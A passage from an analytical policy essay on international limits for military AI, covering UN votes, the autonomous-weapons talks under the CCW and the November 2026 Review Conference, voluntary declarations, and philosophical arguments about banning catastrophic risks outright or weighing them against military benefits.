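The United States opposed this demand even though it has made a similar promise. The resolution covers whole command systems, not only the decision to launch, and it presents human control as a temporary measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". A government can keep humans in charge of its missiles and still not want the General Assembly to supervise how it does so or remind it to disarm. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states that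 limits what the resolution can achieve.

The vote therefore gives some evidence that the nuclear powers will resist outside rules on the software around the launch decision, but little evidence that they want autonomous launch.

### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

Most proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked states to conclude such a treaty by 2026.

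It is difficult to decide which weapons belong in the first tier. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports growing support for using it to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). The second tier would then contain weapons that an army could use lawfully under conditions set by the treaty. These might include limits on the type of target, the area the weapon can search, and how long it can operate.

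This version is popular partly because it would require so little of states. The first tier would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but using them is already illegal, so the ban would mostly repeat existing law. It could still help if the treaty named particular kinds of weapon or stopped states from developing them. But if each government decides for itself which of its weapons cannot comply, few will put any of their own in the first tier.

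### The ICRC's 2021 proposal

The ICRC proposed a stricter first tier in May 2021. It recommended that states rule out two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- **Unpredictable weapons**, meaning those designed or used in such a way that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects.
- **Weapons that target people**, meaning those designed or used to apply force against humans directly.

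It objected to unpredictable weapons mainly because their effects could be indiscriminate. It objected to weapons that target people because of ethical concerns about machines making life-and-death decisions and the need to protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons under strict conditions. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Armies would have to limit where, for how long and on what scale they used them, and keep them away from where civilians are present. A human would have to supervise the weapons and be able to step in or switch them off in time.

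A ship's defensive gun could meet these conditions at sea. A robot sentry that shoots people without human approval would be illegal under the proposal, while Panwar's rules leave that case open. A swarm that attacks people would also be illegal if it chose its own targets. The proposal would not cover a language model that suggests strike options, because the model isn't a weapon.

The ICRC's two prohibitions closely resemble two of Panwar's three unacceptable classes, weapons with online learning and weapons that hunt people. The ICRC's category of unpredictable weapons is broader, because a weapon can be unpredictable without learning in the field. It is also vaguer, since a general might consider a drone's effects "sufficiently" understood after 300 successful trials, while a humanitarian lawyer might want 30,000.

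### Who wants a treaty

The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states have added protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", so the group did not have to decide whether the instrument would be binding.

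Support for starting negotiations has grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the Review Conference in November. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Some of the states open to negotiating might still reject a strict ban.

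**Russia** contends that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons. It also wants any discussion to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

**The United States** prefers voluntary norms to new treaty prohibitions, but it has been willing to list what existing law already forbids. In 2023, it joined several allies in submitting draft articles that described autonomous weapons prohibited under that law.

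**China** is harder to place. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones, which sounds much like a scheme of risk levels. It gave the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

- they are lethal;
- they operate without human intervention throughout their task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
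- they kill indiscriminately;
- they can learn and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

If a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all five characteristics, hardly any army would want one that qualifies. An engineer could move a swarm out of the unacceptable category by adding an off switch, even if nobody would have time to use it. China can therefore support a ban without giving up much, and so can other states that would ban only weapons nobody can control.

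### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a major review conference about every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Once talks began, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the central sentence changed as delegates tried to satisfy the two countries.

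| When | What the experts would be told to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with weaker alternatives in brackets, such as "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
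| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had given up any guarantee that the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to Guterres's phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The final text contains neither. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether the result becomes a binding protocol.

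Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold was more critical, concluding that states serious about the problem would have to address it elsewhere.

The Swiss point is valid but minor. Since 2023 the experts had been formulating elements of an instrument, and now they have to write the instrument itself by a deadline. But they could satisfy the new wording with a document that restates existing law and binds nobody.

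Russia was a more visible obstacle than the United States. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) singled out Russia on the last scheduled day, and Løvold heard that the Russian delegation claimed it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States had also worked to weaken the text, and if Russia had cooperated, American diplomats might just have had to object more openly. Reports from the conference did not name China as a main obstacle.

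### The Political Declaration

Outside the UN, governments have tried to agree on good practice for all military AI, including decision-support systems. The United States published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

Endorsers commit to about ten measures. For example, they should conduct legal reviews, train the people who use military AI, and test systems throughout their life cycle. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded.

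An army that followed all of these measures would avoid many accidents, but the declaration doesn't forbid any weapon or use. The first version included a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. This was its only real limit, and the United States removed it from the revised version, which made the declaration easier to endorse.

### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) address similar issues and include companies and researchers as well as governments. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023.

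At the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". It called for human control over nuclear weapons use and for stopping terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration of 20 principles. Those countries affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. They also agreed to share information about national oversight where consistent with national security. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35. The United States and China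 declined to endorse the declaration, and Russia has endorsed none of the three summit texts.

Support may have fallen partly because the promises became more specific, since a general call to be responsible is easy to sign. But the A Coruña principles were still voluntary and fairly mild, and American policy had changed since Seoul. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A government with that view might refuse to sign even a text it could easily follow.

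The 35 endorsers include several major military powers, so their promises have some value. However, a voluntary promise works best when rivals make it too. French and British generals may be reluctant to spend months on extra testing if they think Russia will not.

### The General Assembly and military AI

The General Assembly has the advantage that every UN member can vote and none can veto. Its 2024 resolution on military AI, 79/239, affirmed that international law applies throughout a system's life cycle. According to a UN committee record, it also asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, mainly on uses other than autonomous weapons. The follow-up, resolution 80/58, led to the informal exchanges in Geneva.

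The votes below show how much support the different subjects have attracted.

| Subject | Stage and date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | First Committee, November 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Military AI in general | First Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
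| AI in nuclear command | First Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

Only Russia and North Korea opposed the first resolution on military AI. A year later the United States voted against its successor, although the total in favour barely changed. Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the only votes against the December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. The 2025 draft resolution on these weapons asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

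A state can vote to discuss military AI without accepting any limit on it, so a large majority for a resolution does not necessarily show support for limits. In 2025, about 94% of states voting or abstaining supported the general resolution, and about 69% supported the more demanding one on nuclear command.

The Assembly returned to the subject in autumn 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* apparently refers to that session's vote. If so, support recovered to 163 states from 156 the year before. It is less clear what the Assembly did about military AI in general, or about nuclear command, which was also on its agenda.

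### The Geneva exchanges

The exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026 were the first UN meeting devoted to military AI as a whole. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend. The absence was serious because the US military's Maven system was one of those under discussion.

Many participants warned that AI leaves commanders less time for judgment and could increase civilian casualties and the danger of escalation. Many also insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons. They agreed less about conventional targeting. The options ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed anything binding.

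Participants mostly agreed that more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states spend the following months preparing possible next steps for the General Assembly. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN discussions as a new forum for governing military AI. This forum is useful because it covers the software that recommends what to attack, which the CCW's talks on weapons do not.

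### The call for a moratorium on AI targeting

Before the Geneva meeting, Human Rights Watch had urged states to adopt a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. Unlike the two-tier approach, the moratorium would cover systems such as Maven and Lavender even when an officer approves every target.

A government can start a moratorium immediately, without waiting for other governments to agree as it would with a treaty. A moratorium also pressures armies to support new rules, because they cannot resume using the software until the rules exist.

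For the same reason, armies that already depend on such software are unlikely to agree to the moratorium. The United States had made Maven a permanent programme three months before the meeting, and Ukraine would probably not give up an advantage during a war. No state is known to have accepted the moratorium.

A moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI would also need a clearer scope. A missile that uses image recognition to steer towards a ship relies on AI, but an officer has already chosen the target. Software that sorts thousands of hours of video to help analysts find a suspicious truck may influence the decision without recommending anything. States could reasonably disagree about whether either case counts as "basing" a decision on AI. A moratorium limited to software that nominates people, homes or civilian buildings as targets would be easier to define and would cover the cases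 that worry critics most.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Limits can also come from a supplier. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic sued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). The government can fairly argue that elected officials, not a company,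 should decide how an army fights, but no law or treaty sets the limits that Anthropic wanted.

### Does any accepted text use a severity threshold?

States do not appear to have accepted any text on military AI that forbids systems capable of causing more than a stated amount of harm. None of the texts they have accepted specifies a number of deaths as a limit or defines a catastrophe.

The Political Declaration comes closest to a limit based on how bad the consequences could be. Endorsers agree that senior officials should oversee military AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. But the declaration doesn't define "high-consequence", and it calls only for supervision by a more senior person, much as the American safety standard does. A general could judge a system high-consequence, oversee it carefully and still use it. Bessent's "major military actions" is a similar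 category, but his version would at least require a human to be involved.

Governments single out nuclear weapons in their promises because these weapons can destroy cities. But they defined the limit by the type of weapon and the need for a human decision, so nobody has to estimate deaths to apply it. The same is true of the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

The proposals for autonomous weapons depend even less on severity, so the strictest rules would not necessarily apply to the deadliest systems. Under the ICRC's proposal, a small drone that picks out and kills one soldier would be illegal, while an autonomous missile that sinks a warship with 300 people aboard could be legal. This is consistent, because the ICRC objects to machines targeting people, not to large numbers of military deaths.

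States have practical reasons to base limits on who approves attacks rather than on how many civilians might die. An army can at least describe who approves its attacks, whereas governments could easily dispute the forecast needed to apply a threshold such as "more than 1,000 civilian deaths". Such a threshold would also imply that 900 deaths were acceptable, which few diplomats would want to defend.

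Because these limits leave out severity, they do not cover some of the worst dangers. If officers use software to nominate 30,000 targets and spend 20 seconds approving each one, humans have made all the decisions and no autonomous weapon has fired. The campaign could kill thousands of civilians without breaking any limit that states have so far accepted specifically for AI.

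## Should catastrophic risks be forbidden outright or weighed against military benefits?

Governments that promise to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons ruled out that use without first estimating how often the AI would go wrong. For almost everything else, armies weigh risks against benefits, and many officers would like to keep doing so. A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to choose between these approaches.

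### An invented example

Suppose an AI system that coordinates a country's air defences and air strikes saves 500 civilian lives a year, but each year also has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. If every death counts equally, the expected deaths equal the lives saved when *p* × 10,000,000 = 500, which makes *p* 1 in 20,000.

| True value of *p* | Average deaths a year from disasters | Average effect of using the system |
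|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 more deaths a year |
| 1 in 20,000 | 500 | None |
| 1 in 200,000 | 50 | 450 fewer deaths a year |

By the 3/*n* rule, the army would need about 60,000 years of trials without a failure to show that *p* is below the break-even point, and the system's critics can't show that *p* is above it either.

Using the system wouldn't settle the argument. If *p* is really 1 in 2,000, the system does ten times as much harm as good on average. But there is still a 99% chance that twenty years will pass without a disaster, and by then the army will have counted 10,000 civilians spared.

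An exact probability isn't always necessary. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends break-even analysis when experts can agree on a range for the costs or benefits but not on the probabilities within it. The same idea works for *p*. The army should use the system if everyone agrees that *p* lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, and shouldn't if everyone agrees that it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. But break-even analysis can't settle the decision if the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and for most military catastrophes a realistic range is probably at least that wide.

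The break-even figure also assumes that 10 million deaths at once are exactly 20,000 times as bad as 500. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving the worst case more weight than that. One is ambiguity aversion, or deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear. The other is risk avoidance, or caring more about the worse outcomes even when the probabilities are clear. A government that considered the disaster twice as bad as the simple count suggests would need *p* below 1 in 40,000 and 120,000 years of trials to show it.

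### Harm that nobody can reverse

Armies learn from their accidents, but supporters of an outright limit argue that a catastrophe would leave no second chance. In a version of this argument from economics, Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that people who are uncertain now but may know more later should put extra value on choices they can reverse, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. For example, a country unsure whether to cut down a rainforest has a reason to wait, because it can still cut the forest down later but can't put it back.

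In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent irreversible harm later. A moratorium on a dangerous weapon is one such option, because the army gives up the weapon for now but can still build it if research shows it is safe.

One reply is that waiting also has irreversible effects. In the invented example, 500 civilians die in each year of the moratorium. An army that waits could also lose a war, and some countries never recover from that.

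Waiting is also much less useful if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Ten years of research might well show whether engineers can keep a learning weapon within tested limits, so the argument for waiting supports a temporary ban on online learning. But ten years of trials would provide only a tiny fraction of the 60,000 that the invented system needs, so a permanent ban on such a system needs a different justification.

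### Gardiner's conditions for precaution

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrow version of the precautionary principle, which people often summarise as "better safe than sorry". In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls stronger versions "literally paralyzing", because every possible step, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A defence ministry that followed such a principle could neither deploy a missile defence nor do without one.

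Gardiner (2004) avoids this by limiting the principle to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- the decision-makers don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them;
- they care little about what they might gain by taking the risk;
- the risk could lead to an outcome they can't accept.

Gardiner later added that the threat must be realistic. When all the conditions hold, he recommends the "maximin" rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his illustration, quoted by Sunstein, one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, you should take the second option, because the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

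Military AI systems meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| System | Are the probabilities unknown? | Is the worst case intolerable? | Would an army lose little without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most countries |
| Missile-warning software | Yes | Yes | Not if it prevents false alarms |
| The invented system | Yes | Yes | No, it spares 500 civilians a year |
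| Target-nominating software | Partly, though testers can count common errors | It depends on the scale of use | Armies and critics disagree |
| A ship's defence gun | Mostly not | No | No, it might lose the ship |

An outright ban best suits autonomous nuclear launch. A government might want such a system if it feared that a surprise attack would kill all its leaders, but it could instead authorise officers in a bunker to retaliate. Replacing those officers with software would gain little and could kill most of the population.

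The invented system doesn't qualify, because everyone should care a lot about 500 lives a year. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter make a similar objection about climate policy in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (2024). They argue that a precautionary principle lets us skip difficult comparisons only if avoiding the catastrophe requires fairly small sacrifices. If the precautions also impose serious burdens and risks, somebody has to weigh them.

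Sunstein adds that the principle risks being trivial, since a society should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if it can do so at almost no cost. But governments often fail to take even inexpensive precautions. Sunstein explains in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that politicians may delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits would come much later. A general in the middle of a war has an even stronger incentive to put off dealing with a catastrophe that might happen in the next decade.

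Economists make a more technical objection, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this is wrong when the probabilities are unknown, because the objection assumes that people can assign them. He accepts that such complete uncertainty is rare in ordinary regulation. It is probably more common in nuclear crises, which differ from one another and can't be repeated.

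The case for precaution depends heavily on the condition that a threat be realistic, which is also the easiest condition to abuse. According to Hopster, researchers on precaution all seem to agree that a far-fetched threat isn't enough to justify it. They agree less about what counts as far-fetched. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his principle, but Sunstein now considers that example badly out of date. Some of the AI catastrophes people fear today may look just as dated in twenty years. False nuclear alarms have already happened, so they meet the condition more easily than an AI that nobody can ever switch off.

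*There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that no single rule or formula captures what people sensibly do to be careful. That may be right about precaution in general, but a careful person would reject autonomous launch under almost any version of it.

### People who carry the risk and gain nothing

The break-even calculation adds up lives without regard to whose they are. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to this in risk management generally, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The usual method leaves out who benefits, who bears the burdens, and whether people chose the risk or had it imposed on them.

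This makes a large difference in the invented example. Suppose the 500 civilians spared each year come from the same 10 million people who would die in the disaster. If *p* is below 1 in 20,000, the system lowers everyone's chance of being killed, and they might reasonably agree to it. If the 10 million instead live in neighboring neutral countries, they bear all the risk and get none of the benefit, and they could fairly object to another country's army making that trade for them.

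*Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) helps explain what is wrong with imposing such risks. Lazar imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills an innocent man trapped inside. In one version, the building has been checked and seems empty, with a 1% chance that someone is inside. In another, Allie hears a voice that could be a television, and the chance is 80%. Lazar argues that she wrongs the man more seriously in the second case, even though he dies in both.

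Part of the reason is respect. By going ahead at an 80% risk of killing the man, Allie treats avoiding an innocent death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. At a 1% risk, the limit is 100 times the profit, which may still be insulting, but much less so. The other part is security. At 80%, Allie shows that she would leave the man's survival mostly to luck.

Lazar (2015) had earlier applied the idea to war, arguing that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was that the victim was innocent, and that this is one reason killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers.

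Lazar's argument about each victim is stronger against careless targeting than against remote catastrophes. If officers attack people on a list that they know is wrong one time in ten, they hit nine real targets for each innocent person. They therefore treat avoiding an innocent death as worth at most nine times what they gain from hitting a real target. Accepting a 1 in 20,000 risk implies a figure of 20,000 times, which shows far less disrespect. That risk is also half the yearly risk of death that British regulators would normally let a business impose on a member of the public. The invented disaster is so frightening because all 10 million people would die together, which an argument about each victim doesn't capture.

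Other philosophers dispute the argument's use in war. Tadros, in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, doubts that killing noncombatants is generally worse than killing combatants. He proposes a narrower principle that covers only intentional killing by people with just aims, so it would not apply to an accidental disaster.

Steigleder and colleagues warn that rights-based theories of risk tend to prohibit imposing any risk at all. Every military aircraft that flies over a village puts the villagers in some danger, so a right not to be exposed to any risk would ground every such aircraft, including those delivering food. The objection about imposed risk therefore supports a stricter limit for people who get no benefit, but it can't by itself establish where that limit should be.

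### Is there a duty to use AI?

Refusing a useful system also harms people, although nobody will ever know who they are. Blanchard and colleagues count this harm as an "opportunity risk" of strict regulation.

Iben Yde of the Royal Danish Defence College goes further, according to Shanahan's paraphrase of her remarks at the 2023 summit in The Hague. International humanitarian law exists to limit the suffering that war causes, so one can argue that states have an implicit duty to use new technology, including AI, to find better ways to limit that suffering.

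The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets gives this argument some legal support. If an army has software that identifies hospitals more reliably than its analysts do but doesn't use it, a lawyer could argue that the army hasn't done everything feasible. But Breeze (2023), in evidence on AI in weapon systems, notes that the standard isn't absolute. An army with little money doesn't break the law by failing to buy the best software available.

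Assaad and Dorsey argue that the evidence from recent wars, including reports from Gaza, fits poorly with the claim that AI spares civilians. Precision can also make an army more willing to attack. Suppose software cuts the average number of civilians killed per strike from two to one, and the army responds by carrying out 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000. Civilian deaths would rise from 2,000 to 3,000.

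Defenders of the software can reply that this is a complaint about the number of strikes, and that an army that kept to 1,000 strikes would have saved a thousand lives. They are right, so an army that appeals to Yde's argument should have to show that total deaths have fallen, or at least would have been higher without the software.

Even if an army had a duty to use AI, it wouldn't have to accept every risk that comes with it. In the invented example, the army should first find out which part of the system spares the civilians and which part could cause the disaster. If the benefit comes from spotting hospitals and the danger comes from letting the system launch missiles without approval, the army can keep the hospital detection and require approval for launches. People who argue for accepting a catastrophic risk often assume that a system's benefits can't be separated from its dangers,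 and engineers should make their generals prove this.

### A country on the edge of defeat

An outright limit is hardest to defend when a country faces a catastrophe of its own. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argues that armies must normally respect the rights of civilians even when doing so prevents them from winning. He makes an exception for a "supreme emergency", in which defeat is close and would bring an extraordinary disaster, such as enslavement or massacre.

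His example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it stood almost alone against the Nazis and had few other ways to hurt them. He argues that the exception had expired long before the bombing of Dresden in 1945, when Germany was clearly losing. In his view, even leaders who are right to break the rule do wrong and have to bear the guilt.

The government of a small country invaded by a large and brutal neighbour would probably use any AI weapon that might save its people, whatever it had promised. Its supporters could ask why it should give up such a weapon in advance, since it might not have time to develop one after the invasion began.

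But Walzer's exception is narrow. He was writing about a country that deliberately harms enemy civilians to save itself. He wasn't defending risking the lives of people in neutral countries, let alone everyone alive. It would also be strange for a country to try to save its people with a system that might destroy them.

Governments are also bad judges of their own emergencies. Many leaders believe that their defeat would be a disaster for civilisation, and both sides in a war can believe this. If a ban has an exception for such emergencies, both sides can invoke it, and the ban won't limit either of them. A desperate government can't use a weapon it doesn't have, which is a good reason to prohibit building the most dangerous systems as well as using them.

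The International Court of Justice left open a similar exception for nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake. Anyone proposing a ban on catastrophic AI should decide in advance whether to allow one. Leaving it unclear would be worse than either answer, because each government would assume the exception covered its own case but not those of other governments.

### Is there a line to draw?

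All of this assumes that states can separate the forbidden systems from the rest. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that this will be easy for unpredictable weapons, because predictability is a spectrum. No real weapon is completely predictable, and a sensible army wouldn't deploy a completely unpredictable one, so the weapons that states would have to classify fall somewhere in between.

In its position paper, the ICRC (2026) identifies a more definite feature, online learning, which particularly concerns it because it may make a weapon indiscriminate by nature. But online learning is hard to use as a yes-or-no test, because a drone that updates its map when it finds a collapsed bridge has also learned something, and few people would want to ban it for that.

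A legal limit can be worthwhile even when risk lies on a spectrum. A driver doesn't suddenly become dangerous at one mile an hour over the speed limit, but a limit is still better than asking drivers to use their judgment. The drafters only need to draw a line in roughly the right place that engineers can recognise. "No weapon may change its rules for selecting targets after testing" would be a better rule than "no unpredictable weapons", and it would still allow the drone to use its map.

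Designers will build right up to any legal limit. In 1922 the major naval powers agreed that ships smaller than battleships could weigh no more than 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than eight inches. Navies soon launched a generation of cruisers at or near both limits. If a treaty required human approval for every attack, some company would offer a system that gave the operator two seconds to press a button.

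The limit on cruisers achieved something even though everyone built up to it, because a 10,000-ton cruiser is less powerful than a battleship. But a weapon with a two-second countdown is about as dangerous as one with no button. A ban should therefore define the forbidden class by a feature that designers can't change without also making the weapon safer, such as the size of its warhead or any connection to nuclear launch controls.

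Forbidding the top level of risk might also make every level below it seem acceptable. Shanahan, for example, describes the second and third levels of his framework as "permitted weapon systems posing acceptable risks", and puts almost all current AI-enabled weapons there. He still wants these weapons rigorously tested, but a minister may remember only the words "permitted" and "acceptable".

HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI in the Military Domain* (2025) recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, states introduced phrases such as "pre-emptive self-defence" to reshape the law on the use of force. Labels for risk levels could serve the same purpose. For example, a spokesperson asked about a bombed school could answer that the software was rated only level four for risk.

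Refusing to ban anything wouldn't stop less dangerous systems from looking respectable, and it would leave the worst ones looking respectable too. It would be better to choose the labels carefully and state in the text that a system outside the forbidden level may still be illegal. The second level can be called "high risk", but calling it "acceptable" would imply approval of weapons that no one has tested.

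### Deciding in advance

A fixed rule is crude, but its great advantage over weighing risks against benefits is that people can follow it when they are frightened, tired or in a hurry. A commander with ten minutes to stop an attack can't estimate whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200,000, but can know whether an order is forbidden. An engineer whose manager wants a safety interlock removed by Friday is also in a stronger position to refuse by citing a rule than by citing a risk estimate that the manager can change.

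Weighing risks against benefits is especially unreliable when the people doing it want a particular answer. Nobody can check an estimate of *p* in the invented example, so an army that wants the system can choose 1 in 200,000 and describe that estimate as cautious. A rule lets people decide in advance, when fewer of them are trying to win a war.

An outright ban still requires weighing, because whoever drafts the rule has to compare the risks and benefits. Shanahan's top level depends on such an analysis. The practical choice is whether to weigh once, in advance, for a whole class of systems or again each time an army wants to use one. Human Rights Watch has suggested that states discuss both red lines on the use of AI in conflict and how the duty to take precautions applies to military AI. These are compatible, since the red lines could cover a few extreme systems and the duty would cover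 the rest.

A rule may gain moral force once armies generally follow it. Benbaji, replying to Lazar, tentatively suggests that civilian immunity is a moral right that depends on a convention. If that is correct, states could strengthen people's rights by agreeing on new limits, even if exactly where they drew the line was somewhat arbitrary. But the right would also be weaker where no such convention exists.

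A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong. If the hypothetical system is really safe, a twenty-year ban would lead to 10,000 avoidable deaths. The history of environmental and health regulation offers some reassurance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel found that long delays in acting on risks had often led to serious harm, while supposed cases of excessive precaution had mostly been minor and easy to reverse. But this record may understate the danger of excessive precaution in war, because an enemy could invade a country that had been too cautious.

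A ban on a technology that researchers may come to understand, such as online learning, should therefore lapse after perhaps ten years unless states renew it. Supporters would then have to defend the ban with current evidence, and engineers would have a reason to produce some. A ban on autonomous nuclear launch doesn't need an expiry date. Better software would make a launch system less likely to fail, but armies would still gain very little from it, and no test could show that the remaining risk was small enough.

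## Would a binding ban work better than a political commitment?

Even if states agree that some military AI is too dangerous to allow, with autonomous nuclear launch as the clearest case, they have to choose between a treaty and a political commitment. A treaty has more legal force, but the countries with the most advanced weapons are the least likely to join one, and it is hard to check what software another army is running.

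### Six ways to set a limit

The options below run roughly from the least legal force to the most.

| Instrument | Who could adopt it | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|
| National policy | One government | Punishment for officers who disobey, but nothing for a government that changes the policy |
| Joint statement | Two or more governments | Embarrassment and lost trust |
| Notification and incident reporting | Rivals, or a larger group | The other side may stop sharing information |
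| Moratorium | One state or a group | Criticism, and other states may resume too |
| Protocol to the CCW | The treaty's members, by consensus | A violation of international law, with possible claims for compensation |
| Separate treaty | Any willing group of states | The same, plus any penalties in the treaty |

**National policy** is the quickest option because a government can adopt it alone. Shanahan noted in 2024 that no other military had published a document like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. An officer who ignores the directive risks their career, so it may change behaviour more than a vague treaty would. But a new government can drop a policy quickly, as the White House did with Biden's list of prohibited uses.

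**Joint statements** suit rivals who want to avoid accidents without giving up weapons. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, recommends that American and Chinese experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. It also concedes that China has a poor record of keeping such promises, including those it made in a 2015 cybersecurity deal. When American officials accused China of breaking that deal, they had no agreed penalty to apply.

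**Notification** means telling a rival about something before it causes alarm. In a reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl suggests that the United States and China announce peacetime exercises involving drone swarms and share the safety lessons afterwards. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum to agree on definitions, exchange information, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents that occur, modelled on an existing forum where the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Chinese and European experts also favoured prompt communication about incidents, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). These measures would not ban anything, but they could stop an accident from starting a war.

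**A moratorium** is temporary, so it suits online learning better than autonomous nuclear launch.

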